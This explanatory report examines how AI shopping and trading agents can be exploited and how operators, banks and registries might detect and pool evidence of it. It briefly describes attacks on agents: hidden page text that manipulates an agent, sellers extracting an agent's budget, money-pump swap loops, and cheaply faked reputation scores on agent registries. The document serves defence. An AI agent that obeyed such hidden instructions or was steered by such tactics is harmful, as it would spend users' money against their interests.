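| Subject | Example of a warning sign | Would pooling help? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The site is a week old and earlier buyers received nothing | Yes, since one operator may have no earlier deals with the seller |
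| Price | A bundle costs $290 when its parts sell for $200 | A little, though public prices may be enough |
| Page | Text invisible to people but readable by an agent | Yes, if the same text appears on other sites |
| Negotiation | The seller asks for the budget and then offers just below it | Yes, to show that the seller does this repeatedly |

A shopping agent also has more time. Few users would mind if it took ten extra seconds, which is long enough for a second model to check the whole page for signs of a scam. Models in the scam-website tests were good at spotting scams when asked directly, but false alarms matter here too. If such a check wrongly flagged 1% of honest sites, and one deal in a thousand was fraudulent, about 9% of its alarms would be right.

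Banks will also score the payment, though some of their usual features may mislead them. For example, a purchase at 3 a.m. is a mild warning sign when a person makes it but means little when the buyer is software that runs at all hours. Lobo (2025), in *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce*, says Visa is giving agents' purchases their own identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. A model could also use those identifiers to learn what is normal for agents separately from what is normal for people.

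Ogunsusi, who works at American Express, also added simulated agents to his synthetic payments and gave each one an identity, a trust rating, a spending limit and a permitted scope. His system detected every purchase outside an agent's scope, but a simple rule can check that. It detected only 72% of purchases by compromised agents, which are legitimate agents that an attacker has manipulated or taken over. These are the closest to the exploited agents discussed here because their credentials are valid. The model had no information about web pages or market prices, so a system that used them might do better. However, the attacks were invented, and real exploiters would adapt.

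### What a signed mandate shows

The mandates described earlier could give operators something that banks lack, which is evidence of what the payer wanted.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) currently uses two kinds of mandate, one for the goods and one for the payment, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. If the user will be away when the agent buys, they first sign an "open" version of each, which sets conditions such as acceptable products and a budget. When the agent finds a deal, it signs a "closed" version for that exact cart. Software that uses no language model then checks the closed mandates against the open ones. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two conditions on the cart: which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy.

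Under *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a related standard that Mastercard developed with Google, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent pays. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information, so a hidden instruction that made the agent switch brands might go unnoticed unless the user had listed the exact items.

If an agent breaks its mandate, the check supplies a label immediately, without waiting for a complaint. This is quicker and cleaner than a card dispute. Operators could easily agree on these labels, since the same software would give them all the same answer.

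But a bad deal can satisfy every condition. One of Mastercard's examples is a request for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Suppose the shop shows the agent a $290 bundle while selling the same items separately for $200. The shop, the items and the price all meet the user's conditions, so the mandate is valid even though the user is $90 worse off. The FIDO Alliance is the industry body that now looks after both standards. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, says that fraud and dispute systems need information on whether a transaction stayed within its bounds, but the bundle purchase is within bounds despite the higher price.

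The user could set a tighter limit of $220, so that the shop could overcharge by at most $20, but the agent would then buy nothing if the fair price rose to $230. As the user tightens the mandate, she has to do more of the shopping herself.

Mandates could still help detect overcharging if operators compared many of them. Suppose agents usually pay 75% of their limit for rackets, but agents buying from one shop pay 98%. The shop may have found a way to learn their limits. A single operator might have too few purchases from that shop to notice the pattern. The pattern wouldn't prove overcharging, because agents would also spend more of their limits at a shop that sells better rackets.

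Another gap is that a trading agent can hold a valid mandate to buy a share on an exchange that has halted trading. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) point this out in *Verifiable Intent*, a proposed extension to Mastercard's standard. They propose that an outside party sign a statement about market conditions, which software would check before the trade goes ahead. A signed reference price could work the same way. It would be easy to supply for a listed share but much harder for a used car.

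### Prices after a trade

For trading agents, the markout could substitute for complaints. It measures how far the price moves against the agent after a trade. If an agent buys 100 shares at $50.00 and the market price five minutes later is $49.90, the markout is 10 cents a share against it, or $10 in total. If the agent had sold, a rise in price would count against it. Trading firms commonly use markouts to identify which counterparties tend to trade with them just before the price moves.

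A markout is available within minutes and doesn't depend on a complaint. But a single markout is very weak evidence, because prices also move for unrelated reasons. Suppose five-minute price changes have a standard deviation of 10 cents, and a counterparty costs the agent an average of 1 cent a share. After *n* independent trades, the average markout has a standard error of 10/√*n* cents, so the 1-cent loss reaches twice the standard error only after 400 trades. Even then, a test that flags average losses above two standard errors would catch this counterparty only about half the time. It would also flag about 23 of every 1,000 harmless counterparties by chance.

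This is a good argument for pooling. Ten operators could collect the 400 trades with 40 each and stop much sooner. The gain would be smaller if their agents traded at the same moments, because one price move would then affect all their markouts.

If price changes are independent over time, their standard deviation grows with the square root of the delay. Waiting 80 minutes instead of five would make it four times as large, and the operators would need 6,400 trades to detect the same loss. But with a short delay, a large purchase can push the price up briefly, and when the price falls back, the markout looks like exploitation even though the agent caused the move.

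A bad average also doesn't show why the agent lost. The counterparty might have found a flaw in the agent, or it might have better information about the shares. An operator may want to avoid the counterparty in either case, but it would be wrong to report a bad average as fraud. On many exchanges, the parties never learn whom they traded with. Operators could therefore calculate markouts for each counterparty only where they can identify it, for example when they ask a dealer for a quote.

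Shopping agents can't use markouts this way, because next week's price for headphones is weak evidence of whether today's price was fair. The nearest equivalent is what other sellers were charging at the time.

### Deals that look bad only in sequence

In a money pump, each deal looks fair when scored alone. In the earlier example, an agent with circular preferences pays $1 for each of three swaps between pairs of headphones:

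| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid | Seen alone | Seen in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | $1 | Small upgrade | Nothing unusual |
| 2 | A | C | $2 | Small upgrade | Nothing unusual |
| 3 | C | B | $3 | Small upgrade | Back to B, $3 poorer |

A score based only on the current deal gives no reason to reject the third swap, because the fee is small, the seller delivers, and the agent prefers B to C. The mandate may not prevent the swap either, if it allows all three products.

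To catch the pump, the software needs a record of what the agent owned and what it had spent after each deal. Before accepting an offer, it checks whether the deal would leave the agent with something it owned earlier and less money than it had then. The record must cover every session and account. It must also identify products reliably, or the seller could list B under a new name to evade the check.

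Loops can occur without exploitation. A customer who returns a jacket and pays for postage ends up where she started with less money, and so does an investor who sells a share at a loss. A single loop is therefore a reason to ask a question, but repeated loops with the same seller are much stronger evidence of exploitation.

Other sequences never return to the start. Suppose an agent reorders printer ink every month and accepts any price up to 2% above the last one. A seller who raises the price by 2% each time will be charging 27% more after twelve increases, though no single order looked odd. Comparing each price with the market, or with the first order, would reveal the increase.

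Card companies already score some sequences of payments. Levitt describes a tourist in Mexico whose card was used at a cash machine and, five minutes later, at a jewellery shop on the other side of the country. Each payment was plausible, but one person could not have made both. The fraud tools missed this, so a programmer wrote a rule to flag such pairs. A newer Visa product, Visa Deep Authorization, can learn some patterns without a hand-written rule because it uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from each payment to the next. But card records rarely list the items bought, so a bank would struggle to recognise that a customer had paid three times to end up with the same headphones, although an operator's own records would show it.

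Spending limits offer some protection even if nobody spots the pattern. Borthwick and Msebenzi note that the Verifiable Intent standard allows for budgets. A $20 total budget would stop the pump after 20 swaps, but a $20 limit on each purchase would never stop it. AP2 is stricter in one respect, since an agent may not reuse an open mandate after a successful purchase. If each swap counts as a purchase, the user would have to sign again each time and would probably notice.

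An operator can find a loop in one agent's deals without anyone else's data, so a consortium adds less here than it does for a fake shop. It becomes useful when a careful seller runs only one loop on each of ten operators' agents. Each operator then sees a $3 loss that could be a customer changing her mind. By pooling their data, the operators would see ten loops, if they could tell that the same seller was behind them.

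## What goes on a shared list of suspect accounts or sellers?

Ten operators that each lose a small amount to the same seller need a way to identify that seller before they can notice the connection. Banks face the same problem with mule accounts, and in several countries they use a shared list. Each entry names somebody or something, is based on some evidence and has a consequence. It also lasts for a certain time, and somebody can remove it. These details matter because every member may act on an entry at once, even if it is wrong.

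### Thailand's registry

Thai banks share names through the Thai Bankers' Association's Central Fraud Registry, which went live in August 2024, according to Fintech News Singapore. The registry grades suspects by colour according to the strength of the evidence. The table combines Thai PBS World's account of the evidence and appeals with a May 2026 police count published in Thairath Online's *Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026).

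| Grade | Evidence | Who can lift the freeze | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A victim has gone to the police, who have confirmed a crime; prosecution is under way | Anti-Money Laundering Office | 829,200 |
| Dark grey | A victim has gone to the police, who are investigating | Cyber Crime Investigation Bureau | 750,800 |
| Light grey | A bank has linked the account to a scam, but the victim has not filed an official complaint | Each bank connected with a loss | 456,800 |
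| Brown | A bank has noticed suspicious activity, but no victim has come forward | The bank that noticed it | about 1,500,000 |

The largest group therefore has the weakest evidence against it. Brown accounts make up about 42% of the total.

The restrictions vary less between grades than the evidence does. From the end of January 2025, banks could no longer process payments to or from suspected mule accounts, according to The Nation's *Bank of Thailand gets tougher on mule accounts with new rules* (2025). People in the black and grey grades also could not open new accounts. Vixio's *Thailand Launches Multi-Agency Crackdown On Mule Accounts* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the central bank extended the bans on new accounts and incoming transfers to the light grey grade and to "dark brown", the more suspicious part of the brown grade. A person whose bank merely found her activity suspicious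 could then face much the same restrictions as a known offender. Banks share information about the remaining brown accounts and monitor them more closely.

The rules for digital asset firms vary more by grade. Baker McKenzie's *Thailand* explains that these firms must turn away new customers in the black or grey grades and suspend deposits and withdrawals for existing ones. But existing customers in the light grey grade can regain these services by passing extra checks, including a video call about what they use the account for. Otherwise, the restrictions last until the customer's name comes off the list.

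The registry is hard to evade because it lists people as well as accounts. By the end of 2024, banks had frozen 1.75 million accounts belonging to 134,000 people, an average of about 13 each. If the banks had listed only the account that received the stolen money, the average suspect would still have had about a dozen others to use.

Thailand's new criteria in March 2026 extended the list to companies and digital wallet addresses, according to Thairath Online's *Technology Crime Operation Center Announces Criteria for Listing Individuals and Legal Entities* (2026). In May, a government committee agreed to share the list with gold traders and currency exchanges, because criminals turned away by banks could launder money through those businesses.

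### Did the list reduce losses?

Thai losses from scams in which victims sent the money themselves fell 79%, from 8.59 billion baht (about $257 million at mid-2026 exchange rates) in the second quarter of 2024 to 1.81 billion baht (about $54 million) in the second quarter of 2026. There are several reasons not to credit the whole fall to the registry.

The drop was measured from the worst quarter on record. Losses often fall somewhat after a peak even without a new policy, so measuring from an average quarter would probably show a smaller drop.

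Thailand also took many other measures against scams during those two years. It cut off electricity, fuel and internet access to border towns in Myanmar and Cambodia that housed scam call centres. The digital ministry credited these cuts with a fall of almost 30% in call-centre losses in February 2025. Banks checked whether the names on customers' SIM cards matched those on their accounts. In August 2025 the central bank clarified new limits on transfers (Tomas, 2025, *Bank of Thailand Clarifies New Transfer Limits to Combat Rising Online Scams*). Between October 2025 and June 2026, the authorities arrested more than 29,000 scam suspects and closed over 351,000 mule accounts (Xinhua, 2026, *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown*). The registry may have contributed to the closures, but the arrests and power cuts could have reduced losses without it.

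The size of the remaining losses is also unclear. The central bank's figure for the second quarter of 2026 works out at about 20 million baht a day, but in May the police put daily losses at 40 to 50 million, perhaps because they count more kinds of online crime. The police figures also show a fall, as their estimate six months earlier was 70 to 80 million baht a day.

The fall is consistent with the list being useful, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. Comparing banks that used the registry with banks that did not would give better evidence, but all of Thailand's commercial banks were using its data within about a month of its launch.

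### Innocent people on the list

In September 2025, many honest Thais could not use money in their accounts. Police and banks had begun tracing stolen money beyond the first mule account, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). If a fraudster buys lunch at a food stall with stolen money, the stall's innocent owner now has an account that received a payment from a mule.

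Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. Officials said only the suspicious sums were being held, for up to seven days, but MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reports that some customers were left with negative balances. Fear of a freeze spread well beyond the customers affected. The central bank explained in Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) that many people withdrew cash, and more merchants accepted it, until payments returned to normal in October.

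It is not known how many of the 10,000 were innocent. When the authorities reviewed about 100 cases, they unblocked only 11. The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money. But in Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing*, a central bank official attributes the low number to limits on how quickly staff could verify accounts. Some of the accounts that stayed blocked may therefore belong to innocent people, especially since an innocent business like the food stall can also have a direct link to the stolen money.

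Banks promised to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. They gave priority to small balances and to merchants who regularly sell food or goods. The faster release was probably the most useful change, since a week-long freeze, unlike one of a few hours, could stop a small trader from buying stock.

In February 2026, scammers gave victims the account number of a charity run by the actress Bum Panadda to win their trust before directing further payments elsewhere. The authorities froze the charity's accounts and then her personal ones, because the procedure covers every account linked to a suspect's identity card. Thairath Online's *Cyber Police Explain Account Freezing of Bum Panadda* (2026) reports that police said innocent holders must come forward and prove their innocence. Naming a person on a shared list can therefore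 do harm as well as good, since a mistake affects all of that person's accounts. It also lets a dishonest seller harm a rival by arranging for stolen money to arrive in the rival's account.

Brazil's central bank leaves more to each bank's judgement. Users of Pix, its instant payment system, can pay someone by entering a key such as a phone number. The payer's bank looks up the key in a central directory, which returns the account details and counts of past fraud reports against the key and its owner. The bank can then treat one old report differently from five in the past three months. Thailand's grades determine what banks should do, which makes a listing harder to ignore, but counts may be fairer to a busy shop that has had one bad customer.

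### Mastercard's list of merchants

The closest precedent for a list of sellers is MATCH, a database of merchants that acquirers have dropped, which Mastercard runs and acquirers must use. According to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro*, an acquirer that ends a merchant's contract for one of the listed reasons has five days to add the merchant, and other acquirers can see the entry immediately. Before signing a new merchant, an acquirer searches entries from the past five years for the same or similar-sounding names. If the search finds nothing and another acquirer later lists the merchant, the system emails the acquirer that searched. A list for AI agents could easily copy this feature by alerting every operator that had recently checked a newly listed seller.

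An entry identifies the owner as well as the business. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* lists the fields as the business's legal and trading names, address, phone number, tax number and web address, plus the owner's name, address, phone number and tax number. A dishonest owner who closes one company and opens another will still match. Each entry also has a reason code. The codes include a fraud conviction and submitting card payments that weren't genuine sales by that merchant, but also bankruptcy and failure to meet card-security standards, so a listed merchant isn't necessarily a fraudster.

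Some codes depend on numerical limits, which affect who is listed. According to Stripe, Mastercard's code for excessive fraud applies when fraud reaches 8% of a month's sales and at least $5,000, over ten or more payments. Visa runs a similar list, with limits of 1.8% and $250,000, for merchants that fail to fix the problem. A small shop with $5,000 of fraud in $50,000 of monthly sales could meet Mastercard's limits but would fall far below Visa's dollar limit. A large merchant with $300,000 of fraud in $10 million of sales would exceed both of Visa's limits, but its 3% fraud rate is too low for Mastercard's code.

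Published accounts disagree on MATCH's chargeback limit. Stripe puts it at more than 1% of a month's sales transactions and at least $5,000. ChargebackStop, citing Mastercard's rules of August 2025, gives 1.5% and a three-month period. An honest shop with poor customer service could exceed either percentage. Stripe notes that winning the disputes later makes no difference.

MATCH is meant only to inform an acquirer's own decision, but most payment processors automatically reject a listed business, so a listing can stop it from taking cards for five years. Only the acquirer that added an entry can remove it, and only if the entry was a mistake or the merchant was listed for failing card-security standards and now meets them. Correcting a mistake therefore depends on the acquirer admitting it. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, criticises slow responses and opaque procedures. It describes a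 merchant that was listed over the wording on customers' card statements and later cleared because its own payment providers had approved that wording.

### What would a list for agents name?

Operators could choose among several kinds of entry:

| Entry | How an exploiter could escape it | Who might suffer by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Legal person | Recruit someone else as the owner | A person whose identity criminals stole |
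| Payment account | Open or rent another account | Someone who unknowingly received stolen money |
| Web domain | Register another for a few dollars | A shop whose website criminals hacked |
| Agent identity | Register another for a small fee | An honest firm that shares the agent's software or wallet |
| Pattern of attack | Change the wording or the method | An honest seller who happens to fit the pattern |

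What to list depends on the exploit. For the fake Russell & Bromley shops described earlier, the list should name the domains rather than the brand, which was itself a victim. Naming the payment account behind the shops would be even better if the same criminals ran others. For hidden instructions, the text is a useful entry because it may appear on many sites with different owners.

An operator often sees only a merchant's domain, while the acquirer has checked who owns the business. Operators could copy MATCH by linking several identifiers in one entry, but they would probably need payment companies to supply the owner's name.

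When exploitation is lawful, it is usually best to list the tactic rather than the seller. A seller who asks for an agent's budget and then charges just under it has committed no crime, so calling him a fraudster would be unfair and might be defamatory. A description of the tactic could instead lead agents to refuse to reveal their budgets to anyone. If operators did want to name the seller, they could follow Brazil's example and report a count, such as 40 deals out of 50 in which his price rose after the agent mentioned a budget. Each operator could then decide whether that was a problem.

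### Cheap pseudonyms

A list has little effect on someone who can easily get a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models people who repeatedly deal with strangers and can start again under a new name at any time.

Suppose a seller earns $20 from an honest sale and $100 from cheating. If she cheats, she goes on the list and nobody buys from her again under that name. If a new name costs $1, she makes $79 more by cheating and starting again than by selling honestly, and she can keep doing so. Cheating is unprofitable only if starting again costs her at least the extra $80 she makes from it. That could be an entry fee, or buyers could distrust newcomers so much that their first four sales earn them nothing. If she can cheat five buyers before she is listed, starting again has to cost at least $400.

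Buyers can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so both start out distrusted. This is the social cost in the paper's title. Friedman and Resnick showed that when names are free, no arrangement can do substantially better than making newcomers earn trust. They also considered charging entry fees, which can shut out honest people who can't afford them, and giving people names they can't replace. In the second approach, a trusted authority gives each person a single name for a given market, and cryptography can prevent even the authority from knowing which name belongs to whom.

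Bank identity checks come fairly close to giving each person a name they can't replace. A person may open 13 accounts, but they all lead back to the same identity document, which is largely why a bank's list has an effect. However, criminals can still use other people's identities by recruiting mules. Khaosod English's *DE Minister Steps Up Crackdown on Online Scammers* reports that about 6,500 of Thailand's listed accounts belong to people aged 12 to 18, and that the government says scammers persuade young people to open accounts for them. A criminal who needs a new name then has to recruit another mule. A list makes recruitment more expensive by using up mules faster, but it can't stop it entirely.

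### Where agents can register freely

Registries of AI agents on public blockchains show what happens when registering a name costs almost nothing. The best known follow ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an agent and lets others leave feedback on it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of the roughly 173,000 registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and listed a service.

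The feedback was in worse shape:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source, directly or through other reviewers. This suggests that one person controls the wallets but doesn't prove it, because strangers may also get their first funds from the same exchange or platform. Two other findings support the suspicion. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came without a payment record or a link to a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

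Scores are cheap to move because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the ratings have almost no limits. To change the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *t*, a reviewer submits a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

An agent with nine ratings averaging 95 would fall to zero after one rating of −855. Even with ratings capped at 100, four perfect scores would raise an agent with four ratings from an average of 80 to 90, and would cost about a cent on Base.

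The standard's designers warn against using the unfiltered average and expect other services to filter out fake reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such general system existed yet. The money at stake was also small. On Base, the median agent whose income they could trace had received $0.70. People would probably try harder to manipulate a registry if more money depended on it.

Many agents have no feedback to judge them by. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that BNB Smart Chain held 62% of all ERC-8004 identities but only about one feedback record for every 20 of them. A list of bad agents would work poorly here because a listed agent could register again under a new identity. A list of good agents based on this feedback would do no better, since an exploiter could fake positive feedback.

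### Making trust cost money

Two recent designs are meant to make fake identities useless without checking who anyone is. Both measure how much money or trust flows to a seller from people the buyer already has reason to trust.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller using past payments. Suppose an agent has paid $10 to a translation service it knows. Another buyer has paid the same service $6 and a data seller $20, and the agent has never used that data seller. The data seller's rating from this route is the smallest of the three payments, $6. An exploiter can create 1,000 fake buyers who all pay his own shop, but they don't raise its rating unless they also pay the translation service. For the shop to get a rating of $6, the fake buyers must together pay that honest service at least $6, however many of them there are, and the exploiter can't get that money back.

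A test of this method used x402, a system that lets software pay for web services, and covered 813 buyers who went on to try a new seller. Putting a fake seller at the top of every buyer's list would have cost $8,259, about 20% of what those buyers had spent. Under a simpler rule that counts how many customers two sellers share, it would have cost only $358. Both methods ranked the seller the buyer chose next first about 23% of the time, so the extra security barely reduced accuracy.

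An exploiter could have reached the top of the largest buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. Average costs hide this weakness, and a criminal would have good reason to target that buyer first. The method also can't rate new buyers and sellers until they have some payment history, it mixes up the histories of agents that share a wallet, and it assumes that the sellers a buyer already uses are honest.

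The main limitation is that a payment doesn't show whether the buyer got a good deal. The accuracy test measured whether the method predicted buyers' choices, not whether those choices were wise. A seller who overcharges thousands of agents without their noticing would therefore have an excellent rating.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits losses instead of ranking sellers. Each agent extends trust to others in dollar amounts. A payment goes through only if a chain of such trust links the buyer to the seller and has enough unused capacity for the whole amount. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports back. If the report is good, the system releases the capacity and adds direct trust in the seller equal to the payment. If the report is bad, it destroys the reserved capacity. If honest agents have together extended $20 of trust to an exploiter's identities, they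 can lose at most $20 to him. In the paper's tests, this limit held even with 10,000 fake identities.

A newcomer can buy an initial amount of trust by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, much like the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick considered. Someone has to grant this trust, so the design relies on honest founding members. It also relies on honest reports, which a patient exploiter can take advantage of. For example, he can gain $500 of trust to abuse later, but he must first fill ten $50 orders properly and get good reports.

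The design works less well for lawful exploitation. If a buyer doesn't report back in time, the system releases the reserved trust as though nothing had gone wrong. A user who doesn't know her agent overpaid may even send a good report, which raises the amount the seller can take next time. Fees are another obstacle. Approving a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, while the median payment in the x402 data was one cent. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on their own server, using past Ethereum transactions and invented payments, so it has not yet been tested against real exploiters.

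### Markets without names

A list of names doesn't help on the many exchanges where traders never learn who their counterparties are. If somebody regularly buys just before the agent does and then sells to it at a higher price, the agent's operator has no name, account or domain to report.

The operators could still share a pattern, such as a warning that prices tend to move against large orders sent at the same minute each day. The exchange knows which member sent each order, so it could investigate suspected manipulation. But if the trader has only noticed a predictable habit and profited from it lawfully, the exchange may have no reason to act, and the operators' best remedy is to vary the timing of their orders.

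## How much does pooling data improve detection?

Project Hertha, the simulation by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, is one of the clearest comparisons of detection with and without pooling. Banks found 44% of criminal accounts on their own and 49% with help from a payment system. Gains were larger in other experiments, but most of those also used artificial data, and some compared pooling with a weak alternative.

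### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* (June 2025) uses synthetic data. An AI model trained on anonymised bank records generated a year of payments for invented customers, whose incomes and spending matched British statistics. This produced 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. The team then added 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. In one type, an account collects money from many others and quickly sends it on to many more.

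Each bank had full records of its own customers. The payment system had only basic details of each payment, but it could trace money between all eight banks.

The team trained the models on the first nine months of data and tested them on the last three. For seven types of scheme, the training data showed which accounts were criminal. The team withheld this information for the other three types, to see how well the models would spot something new. Every model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. These are the shares of criminal accounts they found:

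| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The project's headline claim is that pooling found 12% more illicit accounts. This means the share of illicit accounts that the banks found rose from 44% to about 49%, and they still missed about 51%. The gain for new schemes was larger, at about eight percentage points.

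Since every model flagged the same number of accounts, each extra criminal account a model found meant one fewer honest customer was flagged. But only about 1% of accounts were criminal, so even with pooling, roughly half of the flagged accounts belonged to honest customers.

The error rate depends on how many accounts a model flags. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. It could find up to 51% of criminal accounts, but then 73% of its flags were wrong. An operator could use a similar score to block only the riskiest deals automatically and ask the user about the next riskiest.

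An earlier project from the same organisation, Project Aurora, reported that collaboration could triple detection accuracy and cut false positives by 80%. But it compared banks that pooled data and used modern analysis with banks that worked alone and used hand-written rules, so some of the gain may have come from the better analysis. Hertha used the same kind of model throughout, so its smaller figure is a better estimate of what the extra data adds.

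### Where the gain came from

Pooling helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, and it doubled detection accuracy for some of them. The payment system was much less useful for schemes that involved few accounts or mixed transfers with cash, which it does not record.

A wider view doesn't always lead to better detection, however. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tested a method for finding launderers who split money into small payments. In its simulated data, the largest bank could see an average of only 7% of the accounts two steps away from a customer, but the researchers found no evidence that this limited view made detection worse. This is weak evidence against pooling, because the method gave no reliable signal at that bank to begin with and the data included thousands of banks with a single customer.

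The Hertha team also tested how banks should use the payment system's risk score. Relying on it completely was worse than ignoring it, because the banks' own models were better overall. Taking the higher of the bank's score and the payment system's score changed a combined measure of accuracy by 0% to 14%, depending on which schemes the team counted. In the best approach, each bank fed the payment system's score into its own model, which learned from past cases when the score was reliable. This improved the same measure by 6% to 26%.

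Suppose the payment system gives an account a high score and the bank gives it a low one. If the bank always uses the higher score, it will flag every such account. But a bank that has investigated similar accounts may have learned that the high score is usually right when money is sent on to several banks, and usually wrong when the customer mostly uses cash. It can then flag only the first kind of account.

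### The need for confirmed cases

That approach works only if banks investigate accounts and record the results, because these records are the labels that a model learns from. In Hertha, the payment system's models found 39% of criminal accounts when they trained on labels. Models without labels, which looked for unusual behaviour, found 6%. That is better than chance, since flagging 1% of accounts at random would have found about 1% of the criminal ones. But 92% to 95% of their flags were wrong, because many honest people also behave unusually.

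Labels from old schemes also helped detect new ones. The models trained on those labels found 31% of the accounts in schemes they had never seen, compared with 5% for the models without labels. But the new schemes partly resembled the old ones. One had the same "stack" structure as a scheme in the training data, and some of its warning signs, such as a new account whose behaviour changes abruptly, also appeared in the earlier schemes. Less familiar schemes might be harder to detect.

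Real labels are also less complete than simulated ones. The simulation recorded every criminal account in the known schemes, but a real bank knows only about the cases someone has discovered. Europol estimates that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit money. A model that learns from discovered cases may become very good at finding careless criminals while classifying careful ones as honest.

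Banks also do not always mean the same thing by a label. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) argues that the US payments industry has enough fraud data but does not agree on what the data means. If one bank records a disputed purchase as fraud and another records a similar one as a complaint about a seller, a model trained on both banks' data gets contradictory labels.

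The BIS Innovation Hub suggests getting the first labels from sources such as banks' past reports, police intelligence and artificial examples. The banks would then need to keep reporting what happened to each flagged account so that the payment system could retrain its model.

### Training a shared model without sharing the data

Federated learning usually works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends every bank the same model. The model contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how much each feature of a payment affects the risk score.
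2. Each bank trains its copy on its own payments, which changes the weights.
3. Each bank sends back the new weights, or the changes to them, but keeps the payments.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, usually giving more influence to banks with more data, and sends out the improved model.
5. The banks repeat the process until the model stops improving.

For example, suppose a bank with 200,000 payments sets the weight on "first payment to this account" at 0.9, and a bank with 100,000 payments sets it at 0.3. The average is (2 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.7. The smaller bank now treats first payments as riskier than it would have using only its own customers' records.

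Swift, a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, tested a shared fraud detection model with 13 international institutions, using ten million artificial transactions. Swift (2025) reports that the model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. The announcement gives no detection rates, so "twice" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. A bank would also need to know whether false alarms increased too.

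In a separate test, the participants checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time, using techniques that kept customers' data private. Swift planned a second phase on real transactions but does not appear to have published results from it.

Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, give more detail about a similar experiment. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three large banks and a security company, created five artificial banks with 200,000 payments each. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught, *c*, with the share of alarms that are right, *a*:

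F1 = 2*ca* / (*c* + *a*)

A model that catches 90% of frauds scores 0.90 if 90% of its alarms are right, and 0.64 if only half are.

The banks averaged 0.643 when each trained alone and 0.903 with federated learning. Putting all the data in one place gave 0.925, so keeping it separate lowered the score only slightly. The shared model stabilised within three to five rounds.

Most of the improvement came from types of fraud that were missing from a bank's own training data. After federated training, banks scored above 0.94 on these types. This supports the basic case for pooling, but the gain was so large because the researchers had deliberately given each bank different frauds, and a bank training alone could hardly learn to recognise the ones it lacked. Real banks have more overlap in the frauds they see, so they would probably gain less.

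Federated learning doesn't guarantee privacy, because someone who studies a bank's weights may be able to infer facts about its customers. Roth and colleagues therefore also tested adding random noise during training. A moderate amount reduced the F1 score from 0.920 to 0.879, and the strongest setting reduced it to 0.791, losing nearly half of the gain over banks training alone. They assumed every participant was honest, so they did not test what would happen if a member deliberately sent bad weights.

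### Evidence from real payments

Many studies use simulated data because banks can rarely publish their customers' transactions. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) points out that artificial data can't fully reproduce messy records, uncertain labels or criminals who adapt. Results can also vary widely between simulations. In Tian, Gong and colleagues' *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025), one standard detection method had an F1 score of 0.91 on one artificial dataset and 0.05 on another, where laundering was rarer.

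Tian and colleagues also tested their own method on real data from the Chinese payment app Alipay and E-Commerce Bank, covering more than 200 million accounts. They were looking for money that leaves one account, passes through many others and is gathered again at a different institution.

Suppose a launderer splits the money in one account among twenty Alipay accounts. Each sends its share to a different account at the bank, and those twenty bank accounts then pay a single final account. Alipay can list the payments to the bank that trace back to the first account, and the bank can list the payments from Alipay that lead to the last one. Each list might look harmless, but both contain the same twenty payments. To find such matches without exchanging the lists, the firms compare short codes calculated from them.

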